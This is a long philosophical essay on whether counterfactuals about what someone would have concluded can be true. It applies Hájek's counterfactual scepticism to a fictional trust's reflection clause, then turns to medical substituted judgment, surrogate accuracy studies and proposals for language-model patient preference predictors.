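Hájek's next argument uses "might" claims instead of probabilities. If someone had tossed the coin, it might have landed tails. It sounds contradictory to add that it would have landed heads. Hájek thinks this is because the "might" claim leaves tails open and the "would" claim rules it out. He accepts Lewis's duality between "would" and "might", but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that "would have landed heads" and "might have landed tails" can't both be true.

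He supports this with observations about conversation. If I say that the coin might not have landed heads, and then add, "And furthermore, it's not true that it would have landed heads," the "furthermore" will sound odd to you, because the second claim seems to add nothing to the first. And if you claim that it would have landed heads, I can disagree by reminding you that it might not have.

We can easily find something that might have gone otherwise. On a common interpretation of quantum mechanics, a cue ball has a tiny chance of passing straight through the ball it hits. A gust of wind might have slowed the falling cup, or somebody might have caught it. Similarly, Hesketh might have forgotten the calf, and Dacosta might have found the evidence about the mat's behavior unconvincing. If either could have changed the verdict, on Hájek's view it is false that they would have concluded that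 the mat suffers.

The argument also explains why he calls these counterfactuals false rather than indeterminate. The coin plainly might have landed tails, and if that is incompatible with the claim that it would have landed heads, that claim is false. He adds that even if he is wrong and they are merely indeterminate, most counterfactuals are still not true, which he finds disturbing enough and which would certainly trouble the trustees too.

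Stalnaker can resist, because on his reading "it might have landed tails" generally means that, for all the speaker knows, it would have landed tails. Hájek replies that anyone who knows the toss is chancy knows that there is no particular way it would have landed, and so can't think that, for all they know, it would have landed tails. This reply will probably persuade only people who already agree with him about Tweedledee. His better reply concerns the version of Stalnaker's view that Keith DeRose defends, on which people represent themselves as knowing whatever they assert. If the ball might not have rolled, nobody knows that it would have, so nobody can properly say that it would have. Most ordinary counterfactuals would then be improper to assert even if they were true, which fits badly with how freely people assert them.

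### Deterministic minds in loosely described situations

Hájek argues that determinism wouldn't make most counterfactuals true, because their antecedents describe the situation too loosely for the laws of nature to fix a single outcome. This is relevant because someone might doubt that many of the preceding points apply to human thought, since minds may be deterministic, or near enough, that Hesketh would have been bound to reach one particular conclusion.

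One of Hájek's examples is a thin glass that breaks wherever you strike it, except at one tough spot on its base. He says that "if you struck the glass, it would break" is false, because you might strike the tough spot. The argument doesn't require chance, because the problem is that "if you struck the glass" doesn't specify where. Another example comes from statistical mechanics, which can treat the motion of molecules as fully deterministic. Any ordinary arrangement of the air molecules in an office is close to another from which they all rush into one corner. "If I were in my office, I would be breathing normally" doesn't specify an arrangement, so Hájek considers it false as well.

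Hájek's *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025) gives an example that involves no physics, the claim that if we were in a great ancient city on a river whose name starts with "Ti", we would be in Italy. Most of the people Hájek asked thought this was false. Rome is on the Tiber, but Baghdad is on the Tigris. Hájek also quotes Dorothy Edgington's remark that even if coin tosses are deterministic, supposing that you had tossed a coin doesn't settle how it would have landed. You would have to suppose exactly how you tossed it, "down to the minutest detail".

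"If Hesketh and Dacosta had been fully informed and had reflected" leaves nearly all of the details open. They could have read about the mat's chemistry before or after reading about its behavior. Hesketh could have slept badly, and Dacosta could have spoken first. If their minds were deterministic, each completely specified situation would have led to exactly one outcome. But different situations could have led to different outcomes, and the antecedent doesn't specify which situation they would have been in. Similarly, a pocket calculator is deterministic, but there is no particular number that it would have displayed if somebody had pressed some of its keys.

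For a reflection clause, the most important of Hájek's arguments is the one from loose description. The argument from chance depends on disputed physics, and where it relies on quantum accidents, the exceptions are so rare that no trustee would need to worry about them. The argument from loose description applies to any kind of mind, and its exceptions may be common. Nearly every way of dropping a cup ends with it on the floor, but nobody has shown that reflection on a hard question leads to the same answer that reliably.

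The drafters could have tried to describe the reflection more exactly. Hájek accepts that under determinism a counterfactual is true if its antecedent is precise enough to guarantee its consequent, but he thinks the description required for a jump would presumably be too complicated for anyone to give. We could make the consequent vaguer instead, but "if I were to jump, something would happen to me" is useless. We could also build the result into the antecedent, as in "if I were to jump in a way that results in my falling, I would fall", but that is trivial. A clause that deferred to what the parties would have concluded "on reflecting correctly" would be trivial in much the same way if "correctly" just meant "so as to reach the right answer".

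A follower of David Lewis might say that only the closest ways of reflecting matter. Hájek's 2025 paper shows that this can give implausible results. Lewis's second rule favors worlds that match the actual world perfectly over as large a region as possible. Hájek didn't click his fingers at any point last year. By Lewis's rule, if he had, he would have done it at midnight on New Year's Eve, because that preserves the match for longest. The same goes for billions of others who never clicked their fingers that year. If an agreement left the date of reflection open, then by the same rule the landowners would reflect as late as they could, presumably when one of them was dying, which few drafters would want. A fixed date would solve this problem, but the order of the chapters and how well Hesketh had slept would remain open.

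### Which exceptions can the trustees ignore?

Most replies to Hájek set exceptions aside. How much they help depends on how common the exceptions are, so consider two versions of the reserve. In the near-unanimous version, there is a 99% chance that the parties' reflection, however it went, would have led them to conclude that the mat suffers. In the evenly divided version, there is a 50% chance of that conclusion and a 50% chance of the opposite one.

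David Lewis's own reply relies on what he called quasi-miracles. These are events that the laws of nature allow, but in which chance outcomes "seem to conspire to produce a pattern", such as a monkey typing a sonnet. Lewis held that a quasi-miracle makes a world less similar to ours, so worlds with quasi-miracles are generally not among the closest. A quasi-miracle has to be remarkable as well as improbable, since improbable things happen all the time.

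Hájek objects that what counts as remarkable depends on us, whereas Lewis wanted counterfactuals to support an objective account of causation. He also thinks the idea encourages the gambler's fallacy. Suppose that 20 heads in a row would be a quasi-miracle but 19 would not. Then if a fair coin were to land heads 19 times in a row, it wouldn't land heads on the next toss, even though the tosses are independent.

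J. Robert G. Williams replaced remarkableness with typicality, which he defined using the mathematical notion of randomness. A long run of heads is atypical because it isn't random, whether or not anyone finds it remarkable. Hájek agrees that this is more objective, but argues that it implies too much. He imagines dividing the universe into a huge number of small regions, and considers what would have happened if he had blinked at a certain moment. On Williams's view, nothing atypical would have happened in the first region, or in the second, and so on. By agglomeration, nothing atypical would have happened anywhere. But a universe that size in which nothing atypical happened would itself be very atypical.

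Even if these objections fail, appealing to quasi-miracles does little to settle the case of the reserve. It lets the trustees ignore the possibility that all the air in the farmhouse rushes into a corner and suffocates the landowners, but not the possibility that a cattle breeder fails to remember a calf, because there is nothing remarkable about that. The near-unanimous conclusion is safe only if the remaining 1% consists of freak events, and in the evenly divided version neither conclusion is safe.

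Contextualists say that what a counterfactual expresses depends on the conversation. Hájek distinguishes those who locate this dependence in the conditional itself from those who locate it in the antecedent or the consequent (*Counterfactual scepticism and antecedent-contextualism*). On Karen Lewis's contextualist view, roughly, speakers can justifiably ignore very improbable outcomes in most contexts, but mentioning such an outcome can change whether the counterfactual is true (discussed in Stefánsson 2017, *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*). A contextualist can answer the argument about 100 million tosses by saying that agglomeration holds only within a single context, and that considering all the tosses together changes the context.

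Hájek replies that counterfactuals don't behave like other expressions that depend on context. If you say at the start of a party that all the beer is in the fridge, and the conversation later turns to all the beer in the world, you can no longer say that it is all in the fridge. But you can still say that your earlier remark was true, because you meant the beer for the party. If you say that you would come down if you jumped, and the conversation later turns to quantum tunnelling, Hájek thinks you should take back your remark, because the chance of not coming down was there before anyone mentioned it. He compares this chance to a friend who has been standing ready all along to catch you. Whether you would fall depends on the friend, even if you haven't noticed them.

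The comparison with the friend is convincing, but the one with the beer is less so. Plenty of people who heard about quantum tunnelling at a party would say, "You know what I meant," and would be right. Contextualism may well be correct about jumping. It could also make it true to say that the parties would have reached the near-unanimous conclusion, at least while nobody at the hearing mentions the other 1%, but the harvesting company has every reason to mention it. Contextualism can't help when the outcomes are evenly divided, because no sensible standard lets a speaker ignore half of them, and a standard that did would let the other side ignore the other half.

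Hannes Leitgeb proposes a different truth condition. As Hájek describes it, a counterfactual is true if the chance of its consequent, given its antecedent, is very high, and context determines how high is high enough. Hájek's own proposal has the same form but requires a chance of exactly 1, at a time shortly (but not too shortly) before the antecedent would have come about. This makes "if you had released the cup, it would have fallen" false, because there is some chance that an updraft would have held it up or someone would have caught it. Hájek admits that his version leads to scepticism and that Leitgeb's avoids it while keeping many of the same advantages. In the 2025 paper he doesn't insist on his own version.

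With a threshold of 95%, Leitgeb's condition makes the near-unanimous conclusion true and both of the evenly divided ones false. This seems about right, but as the earlier argument about coins shows, agglomeration fails with any fixed threshold below 1. Suppose the trustees have to rule on a hundred creatures, the parties had a 99% chance of reaching a certain verdict on each, and the verdicts were independent. The chance that the parties would have reached all hundred verdicts is only about 37%. It would then be true of each creature that the parties would have reached the verdict in question, but false that they would have reached all hundred. This is awkward but probably tolerable, since the trustees usually have to rule on one creature at a time.

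Both versions face another difficulty. Hájek takes a counterfactual to presuppose that its antecedent was a live possibility at the relevant time, and in 1890 nobody could have handed Hesketh a dossier on an organism that didn't exist. It isn't clear that there was any chance of her reaching any particular conclusion, given an event that had no chance of happening. Leitgeb's condition is easiest to apply to a clause that specifies a kind of reflection the parties could have undertaken.

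Schwarz, in *Unspecific antecedents*, answers the argument from loose description. Bob is on a medication that reacts badly with alcohol, and someone says that he would have a severe reaction if he drank wine. A sceptic points out that some wine is de-alcoholized, and now the remark sounds wrong. Schwarz thinks it may be true and only misleading. Once everyone has both kinds of wine in mind, the audience takes the unqualified remark to cover both, because a speaker who believed that only ordinary wine would cause a reaction should have said so. This is an implicature, something a remark suggests without strictly implying it. "You may have tea or coffee" similarly suggests that you may have whichever you like.

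Some of his evidence comes from denials. Suppose "they would have called off the match if it had rained or snowed" strictly implied "they would have called it off if it had rained". Then anyone who rejected the second claim would have to reject the first. But "I don't think they would have called it off if it had rained" doesn't seem to imply "I don't think they would have called it off if it had rained or snowed". Implicatures, unlike strict implications, typically disappear in this way when a sentence is negated.

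Schwarz's explanation is plausible, and it removes one reason for thinking that the conditional about the mat is false, but it gives no reason for thinking that the conditional is true. On the similarity theory he is defending, its truth still depends on whether the parties reach the same conclusion in all of the closest worlds. Schwarz points out that closeness is a technical matter, and that molecular arrangements which freeze a cup of hot tea may be remote even if they don't seem so. Perhaps reflecting while drunk is remote too, but it is much harder to see why reading the chapters in a different order would be. His reply therefore works for the near-unanimous conclusion only if the exceptional 1% is remote, and for either of the evenly divided conclusions only if all the ways of reaching the other are remote. Schwarz himself says that the reply has little bearing on the argument from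 quantum chance, which doesn't depend on a loose antecedent.

### Facts about what would have happened

If the chances are even and neither half of the possibilities is remote, an answer has to come from something other than chances and similarities. Stefánsson thinks it comes from a primitive counterfact, the sort of unexplained fact that Todd and colleagues rejected. His example is a plate that his partner might have dropped while emptying the dishwasher but didn't. He thinks a primitive counterfact makes it true that the plate would have fallen to the floor if dropped.

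Stefánsson uses a formal model in which the basic possibilities are pairs of worlds (or longer lists, if there is more than one supposition to consider). The first world in a pair represents how things are, and the second represents how things would be if, say, his partner had dropped the plate. The counterfactual is true if the plate falls in the second world. The same first world can be paired with different second worlds, so the truth about the plate could be different even if everything that actually happens were the same. On this model, a full description of reality would include one world in which Hesketh and Dacosta never reflected and another showing how their reflection would have gone.

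The model works against the argument from loose description as well as the argument from chance, because the second world is complete in every detail. Stefánsson accepts that there is therefore a fact about exactly how his partner would have dropped the plate. On the same view, there is a fact about which chapter Hesketh would have read first. He also denies that "might not" excludes "would", since "it might not have fallen" can mean that the ordinary facts don't determine that it would have fallen. He draws a comparison with the future. His plate might suddenly fly off sideways at lunch, but it is probably true that it won't.

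The idea has a theological precedent, as Hájek (2020) notes in *Contra counterfactism*. Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, held that God knows what every free creature would freely do in any circumstances, including circumstances that never arise. His followers, the Molinists, call this middle knowledge, because it comes between God's knowledge of what has to be true and his knowledge of what he has decided to make true. Molina meant it to explain how God could plan history in detail and still leave people free. Molinists cited the story of David, who was hiding from Saul in the town of Keilah and asked God whether the townspeople would hand him over. God said they would, so David left, and they never had the opportunity. Critics ask what could have made God's answer true if the townspeople were free and never faced the choice. The trustees' question about Hesketh and Dacosta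 is of the same kind, but the trustees can't ask anyone who knows the answer.

Hájek objects to how many such facts there would have to be. There would have to be an exact number of heads that a coin would have produced if someone had tossed it 1,000 times, and a similar fact for every other supposition anyone could make. In his 2025 paper, he adds that each of these facts could presumably have been different, so there would have to be further facts about what each would have been if it had been different, and so on without end. He also finds these facts mysterious, because we can film an actual coin toss but there is nothing to film when a toss never took place.

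Stefánsson replies to one part of this, the worry that nobody could have evidence about such facts. He holds that our confidence in a counterfactual should match the chance we expect its consequent to have, given its antecedent. Watching many similar plates fall is therefore evidence that this one would have fallen. In the near-unanimous version of the reserve, the trustees could be 99% confident that the parties would have concluded that the mat suffers, although the primitive fact might still be that they would have concluded otherwise. There would also be a fact in the evenly divided version, and this is the only reply to Hájek that supplies one. But the trustees' confidence would stay at 50% however much they learned about Hesketh, Dacosta and the mat, so the fact could make the clause determinate without helping anyone to apply it.

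### False but worth saying

Hájek doesn't want people to stop using counterfactuals. He distinguishes whether a sentence is true from whether it is assertable, or appropriate to say. According to Hájek, "If I were to jump, I would come down" is false but assertable, because it is close to something true, such as "If I were to jump, I would come down with very high chance." People round very high chances up to certainties, just as they say it is two o'clock when their watch shows 1:58. The 2025 paper calls such counterfactuals approximately true and compares them to the claim that France is hexagonal.

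He also allows that some qualified counterfactuals are strictly true, such as "If Shakespeare had not written Hamlet, very probably nobody else would have." In the near-unanimous version of the reserve, it is therefore true that the parties would very probably have concluded that the mat suffers, and the trustees could often drop the "very probably" without misleading anyone. In the evenly divided version, neither verdict is assertable, because neither is close to anything true.

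Rounding up is not always acceptable, even in everyday conversation. The chance that a lottery ticket will lose is far higher than 99%, but it isn't acceptable to say, "If I bought a ticket in this week's lottery, it would lose," because people buy tickets for the chance of winning. A dispute over the mat may be more like buying a lottery ticket than like jumping, because the company is interested in the small chance that the parties would have ruled its way.

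Also, the clause gives effect to what the parties would have concluded, not to what can properly be asserted about it. If Hájek is right, then strictly speaking there is no verdict they would have reached, even in the near-unanimous version. The trustees would have to read "would" loosely, as most people do, unless the agreement referred only to what the parties would probably have concluded.

Hájek also suggests that free acts may have no chances at all. How often something happens is normally good evidence of its chance, but a person can choose how often she performs a free act. If Hesketh's final judgment was free in this sense, then "she would have reached it with a chance of 99%" is false as well. The suggestion is less persuasive for judgments than for Hájek's example of deliberately raising one's foot, because Hesketh could have decided to raise her foot on half of her evenings, but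 she couldn't have decided to sincerely conclude on half of them that the mat suffers.

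## What has medicine found in asking what a patient would have decided?

Families in hospitals face a version of the trustees' question every day. When a patient can't make decisions and has left no instructions that cover the situation, doctors commonly ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, to make the decision the patient would have made if competent. Ethicists call this the substituted judgment standard. It is the closest thing to a reflection clause that people have used on a large scale. *Clarifying substituted judgement* (Phillips and Wendler, 2014) cites a study in which 47% of hospital patients over 65 needed someone else to decide for them within 48 hours of admission.

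The substituted judgment standard, which asks what a patient would have decided, was first used for decisions about property. In the early nineteenth century, English courts could spend the property of a "lunatic", someone who had lost the capacity to decide, only for that person's own benefit. They couldn't help needy relatives even when the owner would clearly have wanted to, so from 1815 they asked how the owner would have used the money. According to Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, the courts wavered between two versions of this question. Sometimes they asked what any reasonable lunatic would have done, which required little evidence, and sometimes what this particular one would have done if reasonable. By the 1970s American courts were applying the standard to medical treatment.

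### Making an unconscious man competent

Brother Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic religious order, fell into a coma during a hernia operation in 1979. Doctors put him on a respirator and saw no chance of recovery. Fox had left no written instructions, but he had once discussed Karen Quinlan's similar case with his community. He had agreed with Pope Pius XII that doctors may withdraw artificial respiration only when a patient is "deeply unconscious" and "completely hopeless". The trial judge asked what Fox would choose "if he became competent for a moment and consciously faced his afflictions", and concluded that he would have the respirator stopped.

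Fox had almost answered the question in advance, but Nagasawa's *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals* sets out a problem that the philosopher Edward Wierenga found. If Fox had been competent, he would have been conscious. His own principle was to stop the respirator only if he was deeply unconscious, so in that case nobody should have stopped it. In the closest possible worlds where Fox can decide, he apparently decides to keep it.

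Barnbaum (1996), in *Euthanasia and counterfactual consent*, imagines a Rational Man who thinks his life is worth living exactly as long as he is rational. Once he has lost his reason, it seems that he would consent to euthanasia if he could. But only a rational person can consent, so in any world where he can consent, he doesn't want to.

Quinlan was 21 when she stopped breathing after a party in 1975 and fell into a vegetative state. New Jersey's Supreme Court allowed her father to have the respirator stopped. She turned out to be able to breathe without it, and lived for years. To ask what she would have decided, the chief justice imagined her "miraculously lucid for an interval", with her prognosis unchanged. If we imagine Fox this way, he is conscious but knows that he will soon relapse. Wierenga replied that a man who had just experienced one miracle might hope for another and beg his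 doctors to leave the machine on. Nothing Fox had said to his community covered that situation.

Barnbaum and Nagasawa solve the problem by separating the world where the patient decides from the world he decides about. The competent Fox considers the Fox who is lying in the hospital in the actual world, and consents to stopping that man's respirator. Barnbaum compares this with "If I were six feet tall, I would be taller than I am." Nobody can be taller than herself, but the sentence makes sense because it compares the speaker's height in an imagined world with her height in the actual one. Fox's consent must likewise refer to the actual world. If he merely consented to stopping the respirator should he ever fall into a coma, his consent would concern a coma in the world closest to his own, which might not be the actual world.

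Nagasawa admits that it is a little strange to consent to events in another world. Our disapproval of an evil dictator in a merely possible universe, for example, may not mean much. Nagasawa suggests that we could instead ask whether the competent patient would believe that stopping treatment was best for him in the actual circumstances.

Reflection clauses have the same problem in a less obvious form. If Hesketh and Dacosta had been fully informed when they made their agreement, they would have had no reason to leave "suffering" undefined. In the closest worlds where they know everything, perhaps they list the creatures that suffer, and the agreement contains no reflection clause. Or perhaps, in those worlds, mats with nerves already live in the tidal pools in 1890. The trustees should therefore ask what the informed pair would have concluded about the actual mat, and about the word "suffering"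 in the agreement they actually signed. A drafter can specify in one line what the pair are judging, but they could still reach their judgment in many different ways.

### A man who was never competent

John Storar was 52 and had terminal bladder cancer. He had a profound intellectual disability, with a mental age of about 18 months, and had never been able to understand a medical decision. His mother, who visited him almost every day, asked a New York court to stop the blood transfusions that were prolonging his life. The trial judge agreed, finding "clear and convincing evidence" that Storar would have preferred to stop them if he had been able to decide.

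Nagasawa argues that even the repaired version of the standard fails in Storar's case. To evaluate the judge's claim, we would have to find the closest possible world where Storar is competent. We don't know whether that world has different laws of nature or only different facts about his life, or which facts those would be. We also have no evidence of what he chooses there, because he never made a reasoned choice about anything. Even if a normal, average person would have stopped the transfusions, nothing shows that a competent Storar would have been average. Nagasawa thinks the same difficulty arises for babies and small children.

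These points show only that nobody can know the answer. But Nagasawa also says that two worlds could tie for closest, with Storar consenting in one and not in the other. He notes in a footnote that on Lewis's theory the judge's claim would then be false rather than indeterminate. The claim that Storar would have wanted the transfusions to continue would also be false, so the outcome of the case could depend on which claim the court tests.

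There is good reason to expect a tie, though Nagasawa doesn't show that there was one. We can hold Fox's faith and opinions fixed when we look for the closest worlds where he is competent. Storar presumably had likes and dislikes, but he had no opinion about how much pain a few more months of life are worth. A competent Storar would have formed one during an upbringing that the real Storar never had, and it is hard to see what could make one such upbringing closer than another. New York's Court of Appeals called it unrealistic to ask what Storar would have decided if competent, citing an expert who had compared this to asking, "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?"

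### Which version of the patient?

Most patients were competent for decades, so their surrogates can hold many facts about them fixed when asking what they would have decided. But Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, argue that the standard is still "indeterminate in content". Surrogates who apply it don't know how competent to imagine the patient, or what outlook and circumstances to give her. *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* reviews the options considered in the 2007 paper and the difficulty with each.

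| Imagine the patient... | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| as she was when last competent | Many people lose capacity slowly, so her judgment may already have been poor |
| at the height of her powers | Outside influences at that time also affected her decisions, and it is unclear why that time should take priority |
| as she characteristically was | Someone mildly depressed for most of his life would characteristically have been unable to decide |
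| in a mixture of recent, favorable and characteristic conditions | No such patient ever existed |
| in ideal conditions | No such patient ever existed |

These choices can change the outcome. The same work describes Phil, a retired philosopher who lived for rational inquiry and for his family. Late in life he developed anxiety and panic attacks, and even minor decisions frightened him. A stroke has left him permanently unconscious on a respirator. The younger Phil would probably have had it removed, because nothing he valued remains. The older Phil would probably have found that decision too daunting and left the respirator on. Both answers are reasonably clear, but the standard doesn't determine which one to use.

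Broström thinks surrogates should idealize somewhat, and ask what the patient would have decided if she had been well informed, thought the matter through and not been under undue influence. A reflection clause explicitly requires this kind of idealization, and more of it. Idealizing deals with the problem of Phil's panic attacks, but we still have to decide which version of a person to start from. Hesketh at thirty and Hesketh at sixty may have cared about different things, and might still have disagreed after ninety days with the same dossier. The trustees have one advantage over Phil's family, because an agreement has a date. Unless the text indicates otherwise, it is natural to start with the parties as they were when they signed it, whereas no single moment in a patient's life has that status.

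Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, allow that the possible-worlds repairs may solve Wierenga's problem, but object that people who offer them haven't properly understood why it matters morally what the patient would have decided. The usual explanation is that substituted judgment extends the patient's autonomy. Broström and Johansson (2007) had earlier gone through the reasons for letting people make their own choices, in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, and argued that these reasons don't carry over to choices nobody made. For example, it often feels good to run one's own life, but a patient in a permanent vegetative state can't feel anything. We let children make decisions partly so that they learn to make them well, but a patient with dementia won't learn.

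Broström proposes instead that a surrogate who asks what the patient would have decided is showing respect for the patient as someone with her own perspective. On this view, a surrogate who sincerely tries but gets the answer wrong has done no moral harm, and there is usually no need to specify the imagined conditions in detail. This is an attractive account of what Phil's daughter owes her father. It suits the reserve less well, because Hesketh and Dacosta made other people's rights depend on the answer. If the trustees respectfully reach the wrong conclusion, the company still loses a harvest it was entitled to.

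Phillips and Wendler would keep the standard but reinterpret it. They want surrogates to choose the option that best promotes the life the patient valued, and to treat "What would she have decided?" as a rule of thumb. The rule goes wrong for a patient who habitually misjudged probabilities, since a surrogate doesn't respect her by repeating her mistake. Phillips and Wendler say their approach doesn't appeal to counterfactuals, because it relies on values the patient actually held.

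*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* objects that most patients valued several things, and that Phillips and Wendler give surrogates no way to choose between them. It proposes that the surrogate ask, "What would I decide if the patient's values were my own?" Phil's daughter imagines caring about inquiry and family as he did, then uses her own judgment and has the respirator stopped. The paper concedes that this doesn't strictly preserve the patient's autonomy, because the decision is partly the surrogate's.

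Surrogates can apply the mixed judgment standard, but it doesn't tell them what the patient would have decided. If Phil also had a son, the son might adopt the same values as his sister, weigh them differently and leave the respirator on. Both children would have applied the standard correctly. Two trustees could likewise adopt Hesketh's values and still disagree about whether her concern for calves extends to a mat. The drafters wanted Hesketh's own judgment on that point, and the mixed standard would replace it with a trustee's.

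### How accurate are surrogates, and at what?

Researchers have tried to measure how well surrogates apply the standard. They ask a patient which treatments she would want in a given scenario, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately ask her surrogate to predict her answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, which covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that the surrogates' predictions were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them, or if the two had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand.

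Other results are similar on average but vary widely. A table in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives agreement rates from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. One of the studies it lists, with 50 pairs, found that earlier discussion was associated with higher accuracy. But according to *I Wish I Knew*, such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know, which would mean that talking to a relative about her wishes makes surrogates more confident but not more accurate.

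Raw percentages can also overstate how well surrogates predict patients' choices. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study of 200 pairs who considered treatments for an acute stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and 195 of the surrogates predicted that their patient would. Surrogates paired with patients at random would still have agreed with them about 95% of the time. Kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it was 0.18. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug.

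It isn't clear that any of these figures measure what the standard requires. The studies compare predictions with the answers competent people give about hypothetical illnesses, whereas substituted judgment concerns the answer a patient would give about an actual illness, which nobody can observe. Broström adds that if surrogates ought to imagine the patient well informed and reflective, then her questionnaire answer may be the wrong target. He suggests that surrogates might be better at identifying idealized decisions than at predicting actual ones, but nothing in these studies supports the idea, and surrogates might equally be worse. *Empirical fallacies in the debate on substituted judgment* (2014) also concludes that the empirical objections it considers give no reason to abandon the standard. That seems correct, but for the same reason a high score wouldn't have vindicated the standard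 either.

If some patients have no determinate answer, the figures are even harder to interpret. Suppose a third of patients are so evenly balanced that they would say yes half the times they were asked, and the other two thirds would always give the same answer. Surrogates who knew everything about these patients would be right half the time about the first group and every time about the second, or about 83% of the time overall. The remaining 17% of their predictions would be wrong, but not because of ignorance. Some of the gap between 68% and 100% in the real studies may be of this kind, and researchers can't tell how much from a single round of questions. One of the reviews that *Prediction of life-story narrative* mentions found that accuracy improved under forced choice. A forced choice prevents patients from answering "I don't know", which may be the most accurate answer an evenly balanced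 patient could give.

### Software that predicts preferences

Since people predict one another's wishes so poorly, some ethicists have proposed using software. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the idea goes back to 2007, and Annette Rid and David Wendler made a formal proposal in 2014. Their patient preference predictor would use a large survey to find how treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age, education and religion, then estimate from a patient's characteristics what she would most likely want. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a demographic group and ignores her own reasons.

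In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing the P4, a large language model that developers would train further on material such as the patient's emails, social media posts, medical records and questionnaire answers. They imagine using it for S, a 26-year-old woman in a vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Her own writing might indicate that she would want tube feeding, even if a survey indicated that most women like her would refuse it. No one had built or tested a P4 when they wrote, but they cited evidence that language models could already predict people's film ratings and survey answers.

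Some objections concern bias and misplaced trust. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust, and that a system trained on such records could reproduce the disparity. It also warns that people may mistake a program's confidence for ethical authority. Earp and colleagues share part of this worry, since a language model's bad guesses can sound as confident as its good ones. They suggest having the P4 report how certain it is.

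The argument continued in 2026. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the design and offers a different AI tool, while *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends personalized prediction. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* considers predictors for children. It usefully splits substituted judgment into a "Counterfactual question", about what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim that we should act on the answer. Very young children raise Storar's problem again. A program might predict what most people with such parents grow up to value, but that wouldn't show that the infant would have made any particular decision.

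Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will ever know for certain what an incapacitated patient would have preferred, so nobody can check a P4's prediction against that preference. They reply that surrogates have the same problem and that a P4 only has to do better than they do. That reply is fair if there is a fact about what the patient would have preferred and both methods are meant to identify it. But if the patient would have been evenly split, the best possible predictor would report 50%, and a worse one that reported 90% would look more useful.

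A good predictor could still provide some evidence about whether an answer exists. Suppose a program's confidence in what a patient would have chosen rises from 60% to 80% and then to 97% as it processes more of the patient's letters. The early uncertainty probably came only from a lack of information. If its confidence stays at 60% after thousands of pages, that suggests, but doesn't prove, that nothing in the patient's character determines the choice. The trustees could try this with Hesketh's papers, but a program trained on her letters would predict the opinions she held when she wrote them. It would also need a way to estimate how full information and reflection would have changed those opinions.

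### What the parties wrote down, and what they never considered

Parties who leave extensive records make the trustees' job easier, mainly if the records include their reasons. Phillips and Wendler describe a patient who always avoided needles and now needs intravenous antibiotics. Whether a surrogate should refuse them depends on why he avoided needles, and in particular on whether he valued living without them. Similarly, a thousand pages of Hesketh's verdicts on livestock would be less helpful than one page explaining why she thought a calf could suffer and a turnip couldn't. A long record may also show that she changed her mind several times, which would give the trustees more views to choose from.

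How firmly the parties held their views matters too. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) discusses two patients from an article by Brudney who would both refuse a blood transfusion. One is a devout, longtime Jehovah's Witness, and the other is a recent, not very devout convert who has already belonged to several religions. Brudney thinks the fact that the patient would refuse should be close to decisive in the first case but may count for relatively little in the second, because the convert's values are less unified over time and he is less committed to them. Brudney's point is about moral weight, but the convert's answer is presumably also less stable. A slightly different conversation beforehand might have changed it, so it is less clear that there is one thing he would have decided after long reflection.

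Someone who never considered a question may still have had values that bear on it. Quinlan had not said what she wanted, but she was an adult with values that could bear on the decision, whereas Storar had no such values. Hesketh and Dacosta never thought about nerveless mats, but that alone puts them in no worse a position than Quinlan. If Hesketh objected to pain because the creature minds it, she had a principle she could have applied to the mat once she knew enough about it. But if her concern was never more definite than sympathy for animals that cry out, she might have had no more basis for deciding about the mat than Storar had for deciding about transfusions, even though she was competent all her life.

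Drafters can find out which of these is true while the parties are still alive. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* suggests that digital tools should help patients make choices instead of inferring them afterwards. The parties to an agreement could do something similar without software. Hesketh and Dacosta could have spent an afternoon in 1890 discussing oysters, jellyfish and an unconscious calf, and written down their reasons for each answer. They couldn't have anticipated the mat, but the trustees would now have a much better idea of whether either of them had a view that covered creatures without nerves.

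## Can anyone be fully informed, and what follows if no one can?

The clause defers to what Hesketh and Dacosta would have thought if fully informed. An afternoon of recorded discussion in 1890 would have shown the trustees only what the two actually thought. Philosophers who have tried to describe a fully informed person in detail have had difficulty. Most of them were using the informed person to define what is good for someone.

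Full-information accounts of a person's good start from the fact that people often want things that won't benefit them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. People also fail to want things that would benefit them, as when someone who would love pineapple has never tasted it and has no wish to. These accounts handle both cases by tying a person's good to what she would want if she knew what her options would be like. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick imagined someone with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting what she desired.

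Richard Brandt turned this into a test for desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly represents the relevant facts to herself, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. To ground the test in reality, Brandt counted a desire as irrational only if the treatment "would actually diminish it". *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that "would actually" is still counterfactual. The trustees can't use Brandt's test to settle their own conditional, because the test relies on a conditional of the same kind.

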